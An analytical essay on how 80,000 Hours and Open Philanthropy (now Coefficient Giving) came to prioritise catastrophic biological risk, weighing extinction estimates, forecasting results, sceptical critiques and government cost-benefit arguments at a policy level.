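# How 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy justify prioritizing catastrophic biorisk

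## How biosecurity became a priority, 2013 to 2018

Biosecurity means preventing outbreaks of dangerous disease and limiting the harm from those that occur, whether the pathogen comes from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy rank the worst such outbreaks among the world's most pressing problems. Both organisations belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. 80,000 Hours advises people on their careers through profiles of global problems, a podcast, a job board and free one-to-one sessions. Open Philanthropy makes grants, mostly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).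 It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, are not independent judges of biorisk. By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations. More than £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, and no other donor named in 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* had given above £2 million. Howie Lempel led the funder's early work on biosecurity. In *Howie Lempel on why we aren’t worried enough about the next pandemic* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2017), Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours told him that 80,000 Hours had copied the funder's framework and relied "quite a bit" on its research. Lempel later joined 80,000 Hours as a strategy advisor, the role he held when he hosted its *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19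 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. Their shared conclusion may still be right, but their agreement is little more evidence for it than one opinion would be, so it has to be judged on the arguments.

Those arguments support the modest claim that preventing catastrophic pandemics deserves more money and people, whether or not a pandemic could end humanity. They also support the ambitious claim that this work is among the top few things anyone could do.

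### Terms and tests

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a biological event severe enough to endanger humanity's long-term future. Gregory Lewis, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2020 report on the subject, guessed that the danger begins when an event kills roughly 10% of the human population, and acknowledged that this guess was highly controversial. He did not count antibiotic resistance as a GCBR, even under a worst-case model of 100 million deaths over 35 years, because humanity spent most of its past without antibiotics. An existential catastrophe, which is more extreme, is human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

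The bar is so high because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. On that view, a pandemic that ends civilisation is worse than one that kills 5% of humanity, and by far more than the difference in deaths, because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards. Nick Beckstead, writing for Open Philanthropy, said that possible damage to civilisation's long-term path was a major reason for the funder's interest in global catastrophes.

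Both organisations compare problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little is already spent) and solvability (how far extra work would help). Open Philanthropy originally called these importance, crowdedness and tractability. In June 2014 Alexander Berger applied them to global catastrophes in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. The expected death toll from natural catastrophes is low, perhaps hundreds or thousands of people a year, so the importance of global catastrophes had to come from new technologies or from the weight one gives to future generations. The field looked uncrowded, partly because people not yet born cannot hold a government to account. It scored poorly on tractability because humanity has little practice with such events and a funder would struggle to tell whether it was achieving anything. Berger tentatively judged that importance and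 lack of crowding outweighed poor tractability.

### A brief first look

For Open Philanthropy's first investigation of biosecurity, staff read some documents and spoke to four people between July and October 2013: Jennifer Olsen of the Skoll Global Threats Fund, Paula Olsiewski of the Sloan Foundation, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, and Tom Inglesby, who ran the Center for Health Security, a think tank then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The write-up, Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, was public by June 2014, and the funder described the work as "rather cursory".

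Much of it covered existing funding for biosecurity. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012. Less than 10% of that, $478 million, went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. The rest went to programmes that also had other purposes, such as scientific research or general disaster preparedness. Foundations spent far less. The Sloan Foundation had put $44 million into biosecurity between 2000 and 2010 and then closed its programme. The staff could find only one foundation with a dedicated programme, Skoll, which appeared to have spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

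Whether biosecurity counts as neglected depends on which figure one uses. A field with $5.6 billion a year is not neglected in the ordinary sense, and Lempel later conceded that biosecurity stood out among the funder's causes for that reason. The case for funding it rested on a narrower gap, since governments rarely pay for advocacy aimed at themselves and budget on short cycles that favour likely events over rare and terrible ones. A foundation could fill that gap and, with luck, redirect some of the existing spending. That is a reasonable bet, but it depends on influencing much larger budgets, and in 2013 the staff admitted that they had no strong sense of what a new funder should do.

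They guessed that the largest current danger was natural pandemics, especially influenza, which killed about 50 million people in the 1918 pandemic. A bioterrorist attack might well do less harm than a major influenza pandemic, but new biotechnology could produce greater risks over the medium or long term. They knew of no systematic estimates of these risks.

### First place in 2015

In his 2014 post, Berger ranked biosecurity first on his personal list, ahead of research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and of risks from artificial intelligence. In early 2015, Open Philanthropy officially made biosecurity its top priority among global catastrophic risks and set out to hire a full-time specialist.

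Open Philanthropy's staff prioritised biosecurity partly because they saw pandemics as the most likely cause of a massive global disruption to civilisation, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence", and were fairly convinced that preparedness could improve. Philanthropic funding was also still scarce compared with large public budgets. Some measures would help against ordinary outbreaks soon and engineered ones later. Open Philanthropy valued this because work with visible short-term results is easier to sustain, but it also saw a risk that people pursuing those results might lose sight of the long-term purpose.

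The remaining reason was that Open Philanthropy wanted to make a "big bet" within six months, meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million. Biosecurity was complicated, spread across many institutions and full of possible grantees, so it suited a specialist better than the other highly ranked causes did. The AI risk field looked small, and Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to it. Suiting a specialist is a sensible reason to recruit for a cause, but it isn't evidence that pandemics threaten more people than the alternatives do. Ranking biosecurity first in 2015 therefore meant something like judging it the best next investment for Open Philanthropy, which is a weaker claim than calling it the worst risk facing the world.

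The early grants followed the leverage argument closely. In 2015 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a bipartisan group of former US officials that was preparing recommendations for Congress and the White House. The panel needed about $570,000. By early February it had raised about $125,000, all from the biodefence industry, and had delayed a meeting for lack of funds. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had a reasonable chance of improving policy, though it noted that a similar report in 2011 seemed to have changed little. It also hoped to learn how a group of experts would set priorities, since its own staff lacked the expertise. Two years later, Lempel could cite a meeting with Vice President Joe Biden and several congressional hearings as signs of attention, but policy had not yet changed.

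In January 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $16 million over three years to Inglesby's Center for Health Security, by then at Johns Hopkins University. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes two gaps in biosecurity, which had almost no work on global catastrophic risks and too little independent policy research in general. The grant would raise the centre's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million and make it less dependent on government contracts. Only about a third of the centre's funding and staff time would go to global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy accepted this split because disease surveillance, the distribution of medicines and emergency medical teams matter in outbreaks of every size, and because early containment can stop an epidemic from becoming global.

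### From nature to deliberate attack

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had narrowed its target. Claire Zabel, who worked there, told an effective altruism audience that year that the programme focused on events with deaths in the "hundreds of millions or even the billions", proportionally worse than either world war or the 1918 influenza. Zabel ranked deliberate attack as the biggest source of such events, with accidental release in the middle and natural outbreaks low. Zabel added that this view was preliminary and that many people in the field would disagree.

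Most of the apparent reversal from the 2013 guess comes from a change in the question. The earlier investigation was about what was most dangerous at the time, while Zabel asked what could derail civilisation. Lempel gave both answers in a single interview, saying that natural pandemics were much more likely in the short run but that human-caused ones were the bigger concern among pandemics large enough that their effects might last.

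The main argument for ranking natural threats low is that humanity has survived them for so long. Berger calculated that if the species had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving some 300,000 years would be about 4% (0.9 to the power of 30), so the true risk is probably lower. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, its current profile of the problem, repeats the argument with figures per century, following the philosopher Toby Ord. Surviving 200,000 years would be practically impossible at a risk of 10% per century, but the chance would be about 98% at a risk of 0.001% per century.

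Berger mentioned a known weakness in this argument. Survivors would find an unbroken record of human survival however large the risk had been, because nobody would be left to observe a history in which humanity died out. Evidence from other species avoids this problem, since people would still be around to record those extinctions. Infectious disease appears as a contributing cause in fewer than 4% of the 833 plant and animal extinctions known since 1500, although records of causes are poor, and Zabel knew of one confirmed case among mammals. Zabel also pointed to vaccines and treatments, and to the tendency of very virulent pathogens to incapacitate or kill their hosts before they can infect many others. That last point doesn't apply to a disease that spreads long before it kills. 80,000 Hours notes elsewhere in its profile that a person with HIV can be infectious for a decade or more without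 symptoms.

Even at its strongest, the survival argument concerns only extinction and does not rule out a natural pandemic that kills hundreds of millions. The 1918 influenza killed 3 to 5% of the world's population, by Lempel's figures, and the same share today would be 200 to 300 million people. Such an event would meet Zabel's threshold for the number of deaths but not for the proportion of people killed. Setting natural pandemics aside therefore also requires assuming that civilisation would recover from losses of that size. The Black Death offers some support for this, since European societies recovered after it killed perhaps a third of their people. But it never reached the Americas, and no past pandemic has killed a large share of people everywhere at once. Lempel thought recovery from a billion deaths "absolutely plausible" but did not want it put to the test.

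The argument was that people could cause worse outbreaks than nature does, because natural selection does not favour viruses for killing as many people as possible, whereas a person could aim to do that. An attacker could make an outbreak worse by altering the pathogen or by planning its release, and Zabel guessed that altering the pathogen offered much more scope for harm. Gene editing was reducing the knowledge and resources needed for such work, and capable laboratories were opening in more countries. DNA synthesis was also getting cheaper. As the price of an order falls, checking the buyer takes up a larger share of the cost, so companies have more reason to skip it. Governments and professional norms were changing more slowly.

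Lempel roughly estimated how many people a modified flu virus could kill. Scientists had adapted a strain of bird flu, which killed 40 to 50% of the people known to have caught it, so that it could pass between ferrets. If a strain that lethal spread as widely as the 1918 virus, which Lempel said infected about half of humanity, about a quarter of the world's population would die. Lempel described this as a worst case, and 80,000 Hours notes that the strains produced in the experiments spread rather poorly between mammals and were less deadly than the original virus.

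The relative order of attacks and accidents is the least certain part of the ranking. 80,000 Hours shares Zabel's order but says it is unsure. Accidents should be more common because most people who work with pathogens mean well, but attacks should do more harm because someone has planned it. 80,000 Hours supports this with what it calls loose analogies. Road accidents, for example, kill far more people than vehicle attacks do, yet attacks are over-represented among the events with many victims. The biological record supports the order less clearly. One of the best candidates for an international outbreak of human origin, the 1977 influenza, was probably a mistake, since the strain closely matched one from 1950, which suggests a faulty vaccine trial. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Japan's biological warfare in China during the Second World War killed thousands or more, but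 a state carried it out.

Zabel conceded several points to the other side. Travel now spreads diseases around the world that might once have died out in one region. Countries depend on one another for goods, so a local collapse could have distant effects that nobody yet understands. And if history is evidence that the natural risk is low, the scarcity of past biological attacks should be evidence that the risk from attacks is low too. "I would agree with this argument," Zabel said, but kept the ranking. The best defence of doing so comes from Berger's earlier post. Nature has had hundreds of thousands of years to produce a species-ending plague, while biotechnology is only decades old, so the absence of such a plague is much stronger evidence about natural risk than about engineered risk. But this shows only that history doesn't rule out a large engineered threat, and estimating how probable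 one is requires other evidence.

Zabel declined to tell an audience what a dangerous laboratory would cost, so outsiders cannot easily check that part of the threat assessment. In April 2018 Zabel drafted Coefficient Giving's *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* (2018), which treats engineered pathogens as a greater concern than natural ones. It concentrates on viruses because they can be both lethal and highly transmissible, and because few drugs work against many of them at once. It announces plans to fund broad-spectrum antivirals and discusses vaccines that could be ready within about 100 days. The funder left out material that might help an attacker, which is sensible but means that readers must take some of the assessment on trust.

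Biosecurity ranked first at Open Philanthropy only briefly. Berger had ranked AI third in 2014, though a printed note recorded that a colleague named Holden disagreed, and by 2017 Zabel judged pandemics a smaller threat to the far future than AI. 80,000 Hours now similarly considers pandemics somewhat less pressing than AI, but probably not massively so. Zabel also argued that advanced AI might bring enormous benefits if it goes well, while the best result in biosecurity is that nothing happens. In Zabel's view, people who intend harm account for more of the danger in biosecurity than in AI, and millions of people could one day be able to cause such harm. On the other hand, defenders can develop countermeasures without the cooperation of anyone who might build a weapon.

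## Estimating the chance of extinction, from 2017 on

The chance of a disease causing human extinction can't be calculated from past cases because there are none. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried to estimate it using an expert survey, a risk assessment of laboratory research and the historical records of terrorism and war. Andrew Snyder-Beattie later led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme.

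The survey was taken informally at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought these answers "highly subjective and unreliable", so they also made estimates from other data.

### Accidents, terrorism and war

For laboratory accidents, they began with a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. It judged deliberate misuse about as serious, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the figure. They then multiplied by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research, and got a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of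 a pandemic each year. They guessed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, which makes the risk 0.00016% to 0.008% a century.

Gregory Lewis repeated this range in 2020 in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, but its table gives the yearly accident risk as 0.01% to 0.2%. With those figures, the range would be 0.0008% to 0.016% a century. The original inputs do produce the printed range, so the error doesn't affect the result.

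The guess of 1 in 10,000 matters much more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called it "somewhat arbitrary" but considered it very conservative. The earlier steps have more evidence behind them, and they are worrying even if extinction is impossible. A yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% means a 2% to 55% chance of at least one pandemic caused by research over a century. Gryphon estimated that an escaped strain of ordinary influenza could kill 4 million to 80 million people, and other researchers have suggested that a modified pathogen could kill up to a billion.

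Millett and Snyder-Beattie modeled terrorism and war with a power law, a pattern in which every tenfold increase in an event's size makes it rarer by the same factor. Earlier studies had found an exponent of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, which means an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. If the pattern holds far beyond any attack on record, the chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5 billion to the power of −0.5, or about 0.0014%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly would eventually lead to extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.00014% a year, or 0.014% a century.

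The exponent for war, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997, was 0.41, which implies that about 0.01% of wars would kill more than 5 billion people. A new war starts roughly every two years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of these extreme wars, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. Multiplying 0.0001 by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 gives an extinction risk of 0.00005% a year, or 0.005% a century.

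These results depend on an enormous extrapolation, as Lewis pointed out, and something other than a power law may govern events of that size. The starting rate for bioterrorism also looks too high. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 that Gryphon listed, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold, to roughly 0.0003% a century.

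The estimates may also be too low. The records contain no attack that used modern biotechnology, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the main future risk would come from technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They also argued that uncertainty about a tiny probability should make people more worried, because a risk estimated at 0.01% can't turn out to be more than 0.01 percentage points lower but could be several points higher. That is true, but how much it raises the estimate depends on how plausible the higher figures are, which critics dispute.

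### What $250 billion would buy

Even a very small risk can be worth reducing if enough is at stake. The World Bank had estimated that bringing human and animal health systems worldwide up to minimum standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced a century of this protection at about $250 billion. They assumed it would cut the risk of extinction by only 1% of its existing level, since anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical treatment.

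They calculated the cost of saving one year of healthy life by dividing the $250 billion by the number of life-years it was expected to save. They counted extinction as a loss of about 10^16 life-years, roughly the total for a population of 10 billion over 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. At the top of the accident range, the programme would save 0.00008 × 10^16 × 0.01, or 8 billion, life-years at about $31 each. At the bottom of that range, the cost rises to $1,600. The cost is $18 to $50 using the power laws and 12.5 cents to $5 using the 2008 survey. If the programme reduced only deaths from biological disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, a life-year would cost at least $250,000.

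Almost everyone who benefits in this calculation has not been born yet. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future lives, the programme remained competitive with health care in rich countries only under the survey's risk figures. The estimate of 10^16 life-years also depends on nothing else ending humanity in the meantime. If other dangers posed a combined extinction risk of 1% a century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more years, and each life-year would cost about 100 times as much. So the low cost per life-year supports the ambitious claim about biosecurity only for someone who accepts longtermism and expects a very long future. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommended more research on the risks before anyone spent large sums based on such unreliable estimates.

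### Lewis's threshold and his 1%

Lewis's 2020 report covered GCBRs in general, not only extinction. He set the threshold at 10% of the population because that is roughly the worst humanity has experienced. The Black Death killed about that share of the world's people without lasting damage to civilisation worldwide. The epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas did far more harm to the societies they reached. They were a major reason Mexico lost about 80% of its native population in the sixteenth century, and some other peoples lost up to 98%. But the rest of humanity was largely unaffected.

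History is therefore a reason not to set the threshold much lower, but it can't establish that 10% is the right level. A lower threshold would make natural outbreaks and ordinary public health a larger part of the problem, while fewer biological events of any kind would qualify under a higher one.

Lewis put the chance of a human-caused GCBR this century at about 1% or more, and thought a natural one was less likely. He gave two reasons: biotechnology is heading in a worrying direction, and humanity has no long safety record with human-caused risks like the one it has with natural disease. Neither reason supports 1% in particular, because a short track record is a reason to take a wide range of probabilities seriously. Lewis offered the number as an impression, not a calculation. Participants in the 2008 survey gave a higher median estimate, 10%, for an engineered pandemic that kills at least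 a billion people by 2100.

The difference between Lewis's 1% and the 0.014% for bioterrorism is not evidence that the risk of extinction had grown, because Lewis thought most of the danger from GCBRs came from events that people would survive. How much those events matter to a longtermist depends on what the survivors could rebuild.

### Would survivors recover?

If a pandemic killed 99% of humanity, about 78 million people would remain. As Lewis noted for 80,000 Hours, that is far more than were alive in prehistory, and they would have much more knowledge and technology. They would also have hundreds of millions of years to recover before the Earth became uninhabitable. If recovery is close to certain, a longtermist should concentrate on the few events that could kill everyone. Biosecurity as a whole would then become a lower priority relative to AI, where Lewis thought a larger share of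 the risk might be existential.

Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, presented the fullest case that people would recover. Rodriguez, a researcher who had joined 80,000 Hours, found that disasters almost always hit some places much harder than others. Survivors would be scattered, and a single group of around 300 might be enough to rebuild the species. Stored food would last only days or weeks if half the population died, but it could last years if 99% did. At the fastest recorded growth rate, about 2.2% a year, a population that had lost 90% would return to its old size in roughly a century. At the growth rate of early farming societies, it would take about 240 years. Rodriguez's best guess was that regaining modern technology would take a couple of thousand years at most.

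Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Rodriguez was struck by how quickly Hiroshima and Nagasaki restored trains and telephones, but both cities had a functioning country around them. Small, isolated groups have also lost important skills. Some Polynesian islanders, for example, forgot how to build boats. The argument also assumes that the damage would be uneven, which is least certain if someone deliberately tries to harm everyone.

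Even so, Rodriguez's work makes one of the 2017 assumptions look too pessimistic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a 10% chance that an attack killing 5 billion people would lead to extinction, but such an attack in 2017 would have left more than 2 billion alive. If 300 people in the right place can be enough to prevent extinction, 10% is hard to defend. The finding is also more credible because it came from 80,000 Hours and weakens the case for a cause that the organisation promotes.

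Lewis worried about relying on recovery. One catastrophe might set off others, such as a war. The civilisation that emerged might be more authoritarian than the present one, or less able to handle later dangers. Civilisation has also developed only once from its current starting point, which is little evidence that it would do so again. These worries are reasons not to ignore a collapse that falls short of extinction, but they don't show that such a collapse would usually be permanent.

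### Forecasts that differ by a factor of thousands

In its current profile, 80,000 Hours relies most on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and experienced forecasters estimated the chances of extreme events and debated their estimates. Different groups' median estimates ranged from about 1% to 3% for a biological catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 for human extinction.

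The groups' estimates differed by at most a factor of three for a huge catastrophe, but by a factor of 500 for extinction. The forecasters generally gave the lower numbers. If the low ends of both ranges are theirs, their medians imply about a 1 in 500 chance that a catastrophe of that size would kill everyone, while the specialists' medians imply about 1 in 3. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the groups mainly disagree about how far above 10% the death toll could rise.

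80,000 Hours calls these the best figures it has seen but gives three caveats. There is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades, because earlier studies tested predictions about the following months or years. Individual answers varied greatly, sometimes by many orders of magnitude. The specialists already worked on catastrophic risks, so other experts in the same subjects might well have given lower numbers.

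The profile's opening summary is less careful. It says that some researchers put the chance of extinction within 100 years above 1 in 10,000 and perhaps as high as 1 in 100. Some researchers do give estimates in that range, but the tournament's lowest median was 1 in 50,000, and a footnote to the profile lists an even lower estimate.

James Fodor made that estimate in a critical review of *The Precipice*, the 2020 book in which Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next century.

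| Estimate | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | to 2120 | 3% |
| 2008 conference survey | to 2100 | 2% |
| Persuasion tournament, range of medians | to 2100 | 0.002% to 1% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, bioterrorism | one century | 0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, biowarfare | one century | 0.005% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research accidents and misuse | one century | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
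| Fodor | to 2120 | 0.0002% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Ord's estimate and the estimate for research accidents include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. But this difference can't explain why Ord's estimate is about 15,000 times Fodor's.

Fodor multiplied five guesses. He gave a 1% chance that a pathogen able to kill everyone is possible at all, 10% that technology could produce it within a century and 20% that someone would make and release it. He also gave a 10% chance that public policy would fail in every major country and 10% that medicine would fail too. This method helps readers see which step they dispute. Someone who built such a pathogen would presumably try to defeat the available defences, so the last two guesses may be too low. If both were 50%, and the chance that such a pathogen is possible were also 50%, the estimate would be 0.25%,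 more than 1,000 times Fodor's. No experiment or historical record shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) searched Ord's chapter for an argument that leads to 3% and found none. Ord describes rapid progress in biotechnology, a history of laboratory escapes and weak international rules. Thorstad accepts most of this but says it falls far short of showing that a pandemic could end humanity. Gryphon's report on risky research, for instance, modelled at most 80 million deaths. Thorstad also thinks estimates of extinction risk should start from a very low probability, perhaps far below one in a million, so a figure like Ord's needs unusually strong evidence.

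One reader replied that Ord was estimating the risk up to the end of the century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have data on it yet. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment would improve too, and that Ord's 3% still seemed "ad hoc and opaque". Future technology is a good reason not to treat the historical record as an upper limit on the risk, but it doesn't help us choose between 3% and 0.03%.

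Thorstad also relies on expert opinion. He cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who concluded that a bioterrorist would most likely use a less than ideal strain and crude methods, and would kill far fewer people than in the popular scenarios. The best answer is that Jefferson and colleagues described the most likely attack, whereas the case for biosecurity rests on the worst one. Thorstad says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, but he can't establish that from the few groups he quotes. The tournament's specialists, who already worked on catastrophic risks, are no more representative.

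There is also a dispute about who would want to cause extinction. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, says that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s, wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says the research on the cult shows this is false. If he is right, the cult is no longer an example of a group that wanted extinction, and it was the best-known one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also mention a radical environmental group that openly called for human extinction through engineered viruses, but they found no group with that goal that had come close to having the means.

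States have the means, but they have less reason to want a weapon that could kill their own people. Ord suggests that a government might build one as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that nuclear weapons already deter enemies and can be aimed. Lewis points out that biological weapons may be easier for a poorer state to obtain than nuclear ones, but he also notes that a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and past programmes were secret.

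Those programmes provide some of the sceptics' best evidence. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions at its height, but an expert quoted by Thorstad concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a single battle. Aum Shinrikyo had members with advanced scientific skills and still failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 study of past programmes, which 80,000 Hours has cited since Lewis's report, found that many states and groups ran into practical difficulties that had little to do with whether the science was possible in principle. 80,000 Hours accepts that advances in biotechnology probably do less to remove these difficulties than to solve the scientific problems.

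The strongest reply is that an army needs a weapon it can store, aim and control. Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic would not need to control it, and a contagious disease spreads without further help. So the Soviet failure to win battles with disease is weaker evidence about pandemics than it first appears. It is still evidence that skilled, well-funded people find this work hard, and a lone attacker would have far fewer resources.

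Most of the new evidence is about AI's potential to reduce the need for skill. 80,000 Hours reports that AI models have beaten most expert virologists on tests about complex laboratory procedures, and adds that the models tested are now several generations old. But knowing a procedure is different from carrying it out. In a randomised trial of practical laboratory work, 5.2% of participants with access to language models completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the evidence behind the most serious warnings as limited and expert opinion as still divided, partly because no real attack of this kind has happened.

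## The case that does not depend on extinction, from 2020 on

Lewis suspected that most people who doubt the importance of GCBRs agree that the collapse of civilisation would be awful but think it too unlikely to plan for. His 2020 report for 80,000 Hours therefore included an argument they could accept. A pandemic bad enough to threaten civilisation would also kill a vast number of people alive today, and most people care at least a little about future generations. Many measures that would help in the worst pandemics also help in ordinary ones. Efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons, for example, can prevent small attacks as well as large ones. Lewis considered this overlap the most important point, because people who disagree about the risk may still agree about what to do.

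80,000 Hours repeats the argument in its current profile with evidence from COVID-19, which has caused about seven million recorded deaths and, by one estimate, cost the world economy well over $10 trillion. It adds that better masks and other protective equipment could prevent any kind of infection. Drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses might also discourage attackers by reducing their chance of success.

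Lewis tested whether the harm pandemics do to living people is enough to justify the price of preventing them. He took the World Bank's figures for ordinary pandemics, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie had also used. The World Bank assumed that a mild pandemic costs $600 billion and a severe one $3 trillion. If better health systems prevented a fifth of pandemics, the economic rate of return would be 14% to 49%. Lewis found that if they prevented only a tenth, the benefits would just equal the costs. His best guess lay between a tenth and a fifth, so he thought the investment worthwhile, but less so than the World Bank did.

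### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley developed the argument into a standard cost-benefit analysis for the United States. Carl Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy, so the paper is not fully independent support for the funder's view. But American agencies already use the same method for safety regulations, estimating how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

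The analysis covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people. It uses Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Together they imply a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. Such an event would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

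Shulman and Thornley propose a package of defences that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year, as if it all arrived at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

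The assumed reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many possible versions of the world that fit the present evidence, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar.

It is harder to tell whether the biosecurity measures would pass on their own. They account for almost $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. About $176 billion would fund ten years of the pandemic programmes in President Biden's 2023 budget request, and $122 billion would fund a national network to detect new pathogens in water and sewage. The AI measures cost at most $10 billion, yet AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. The package could therefore pass because of its AI measures even if the biosecurity measures were poor value.

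Under the paper's cautious assumptions, $300 billion of pandemic spending pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by about 0.046 percentage points. Ord's estimate of 3% a century implies a risk of about 0.3% a decade, so the spending would have to cut that risk by about 15%. But if the true risk were a tenth of Ord's estimate, even eliminating it would not justify the spending.

In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley avoid this difficulty by considering only pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Such pandemics have happened about once a century, so this means preventing a fifth of them, which they call "easily achievable". That looks optimistic, since Lewis thought a fifth might be too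 high for the World Bank's programme. Preventing a tenth would be worth only $16 billion a year. On the other hand, the $16 trillion estimate was based on 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. The measures might also limit the damage from pandemics they fail to prevent.

This footnote is more persuasive than the main calculation because its plausible answers differ by a factor of about two, while estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of thousands.

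### Ord's objection

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments cannot base policy on the best-known longtermist argument. On that argument, losing all future generations would be such an overwhelming moral loss that even a tiny reduction in the risk would justify extreme sacrifices now. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would reject such a policy.

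Ord disagreed. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit the sacrifices a government may impose, just as people who value foreigners' lives equally need not demand vast sacrifices for them. Others may think extinction especially bad because it would break a chain of some 10,000 generations, and this view doesn't obviously lead to extreme policies either. Ord's own proposal was moderate. He wanted to raise spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of 1% of the world's annual output, and perhaps eventually to 1%.

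The reply to Ord was that such views may avoid extreme conclusions, but a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction $1 billion ought to buy. Being able to answer that question is a real advantage of cost-benefit analysis, though Ord is right that longtermists need not be fanatics. At current spending levels the dispute has little effect on biosecurity, since both sides want governments to spend much more.

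### The price of a life

The result depends strongly on which disasters one includes. Suppose that the $250 billion programme from 2017 removes 1% of the existing risk over a century, in a world of 8 billion people, and that future generations count for nothing.

The 0.014% chance of extinction through bioterrorism amounts to 1.12 million expected deaths, so removing 1% of that risk would save 11,200 lives on average. The forecasting tournament's median estimates for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity were 1% to 3%, which implies at least 8 million to 24 million expected deaths. Removing 1% of that risk would save at least 80,000 to 240,000 lives on average.

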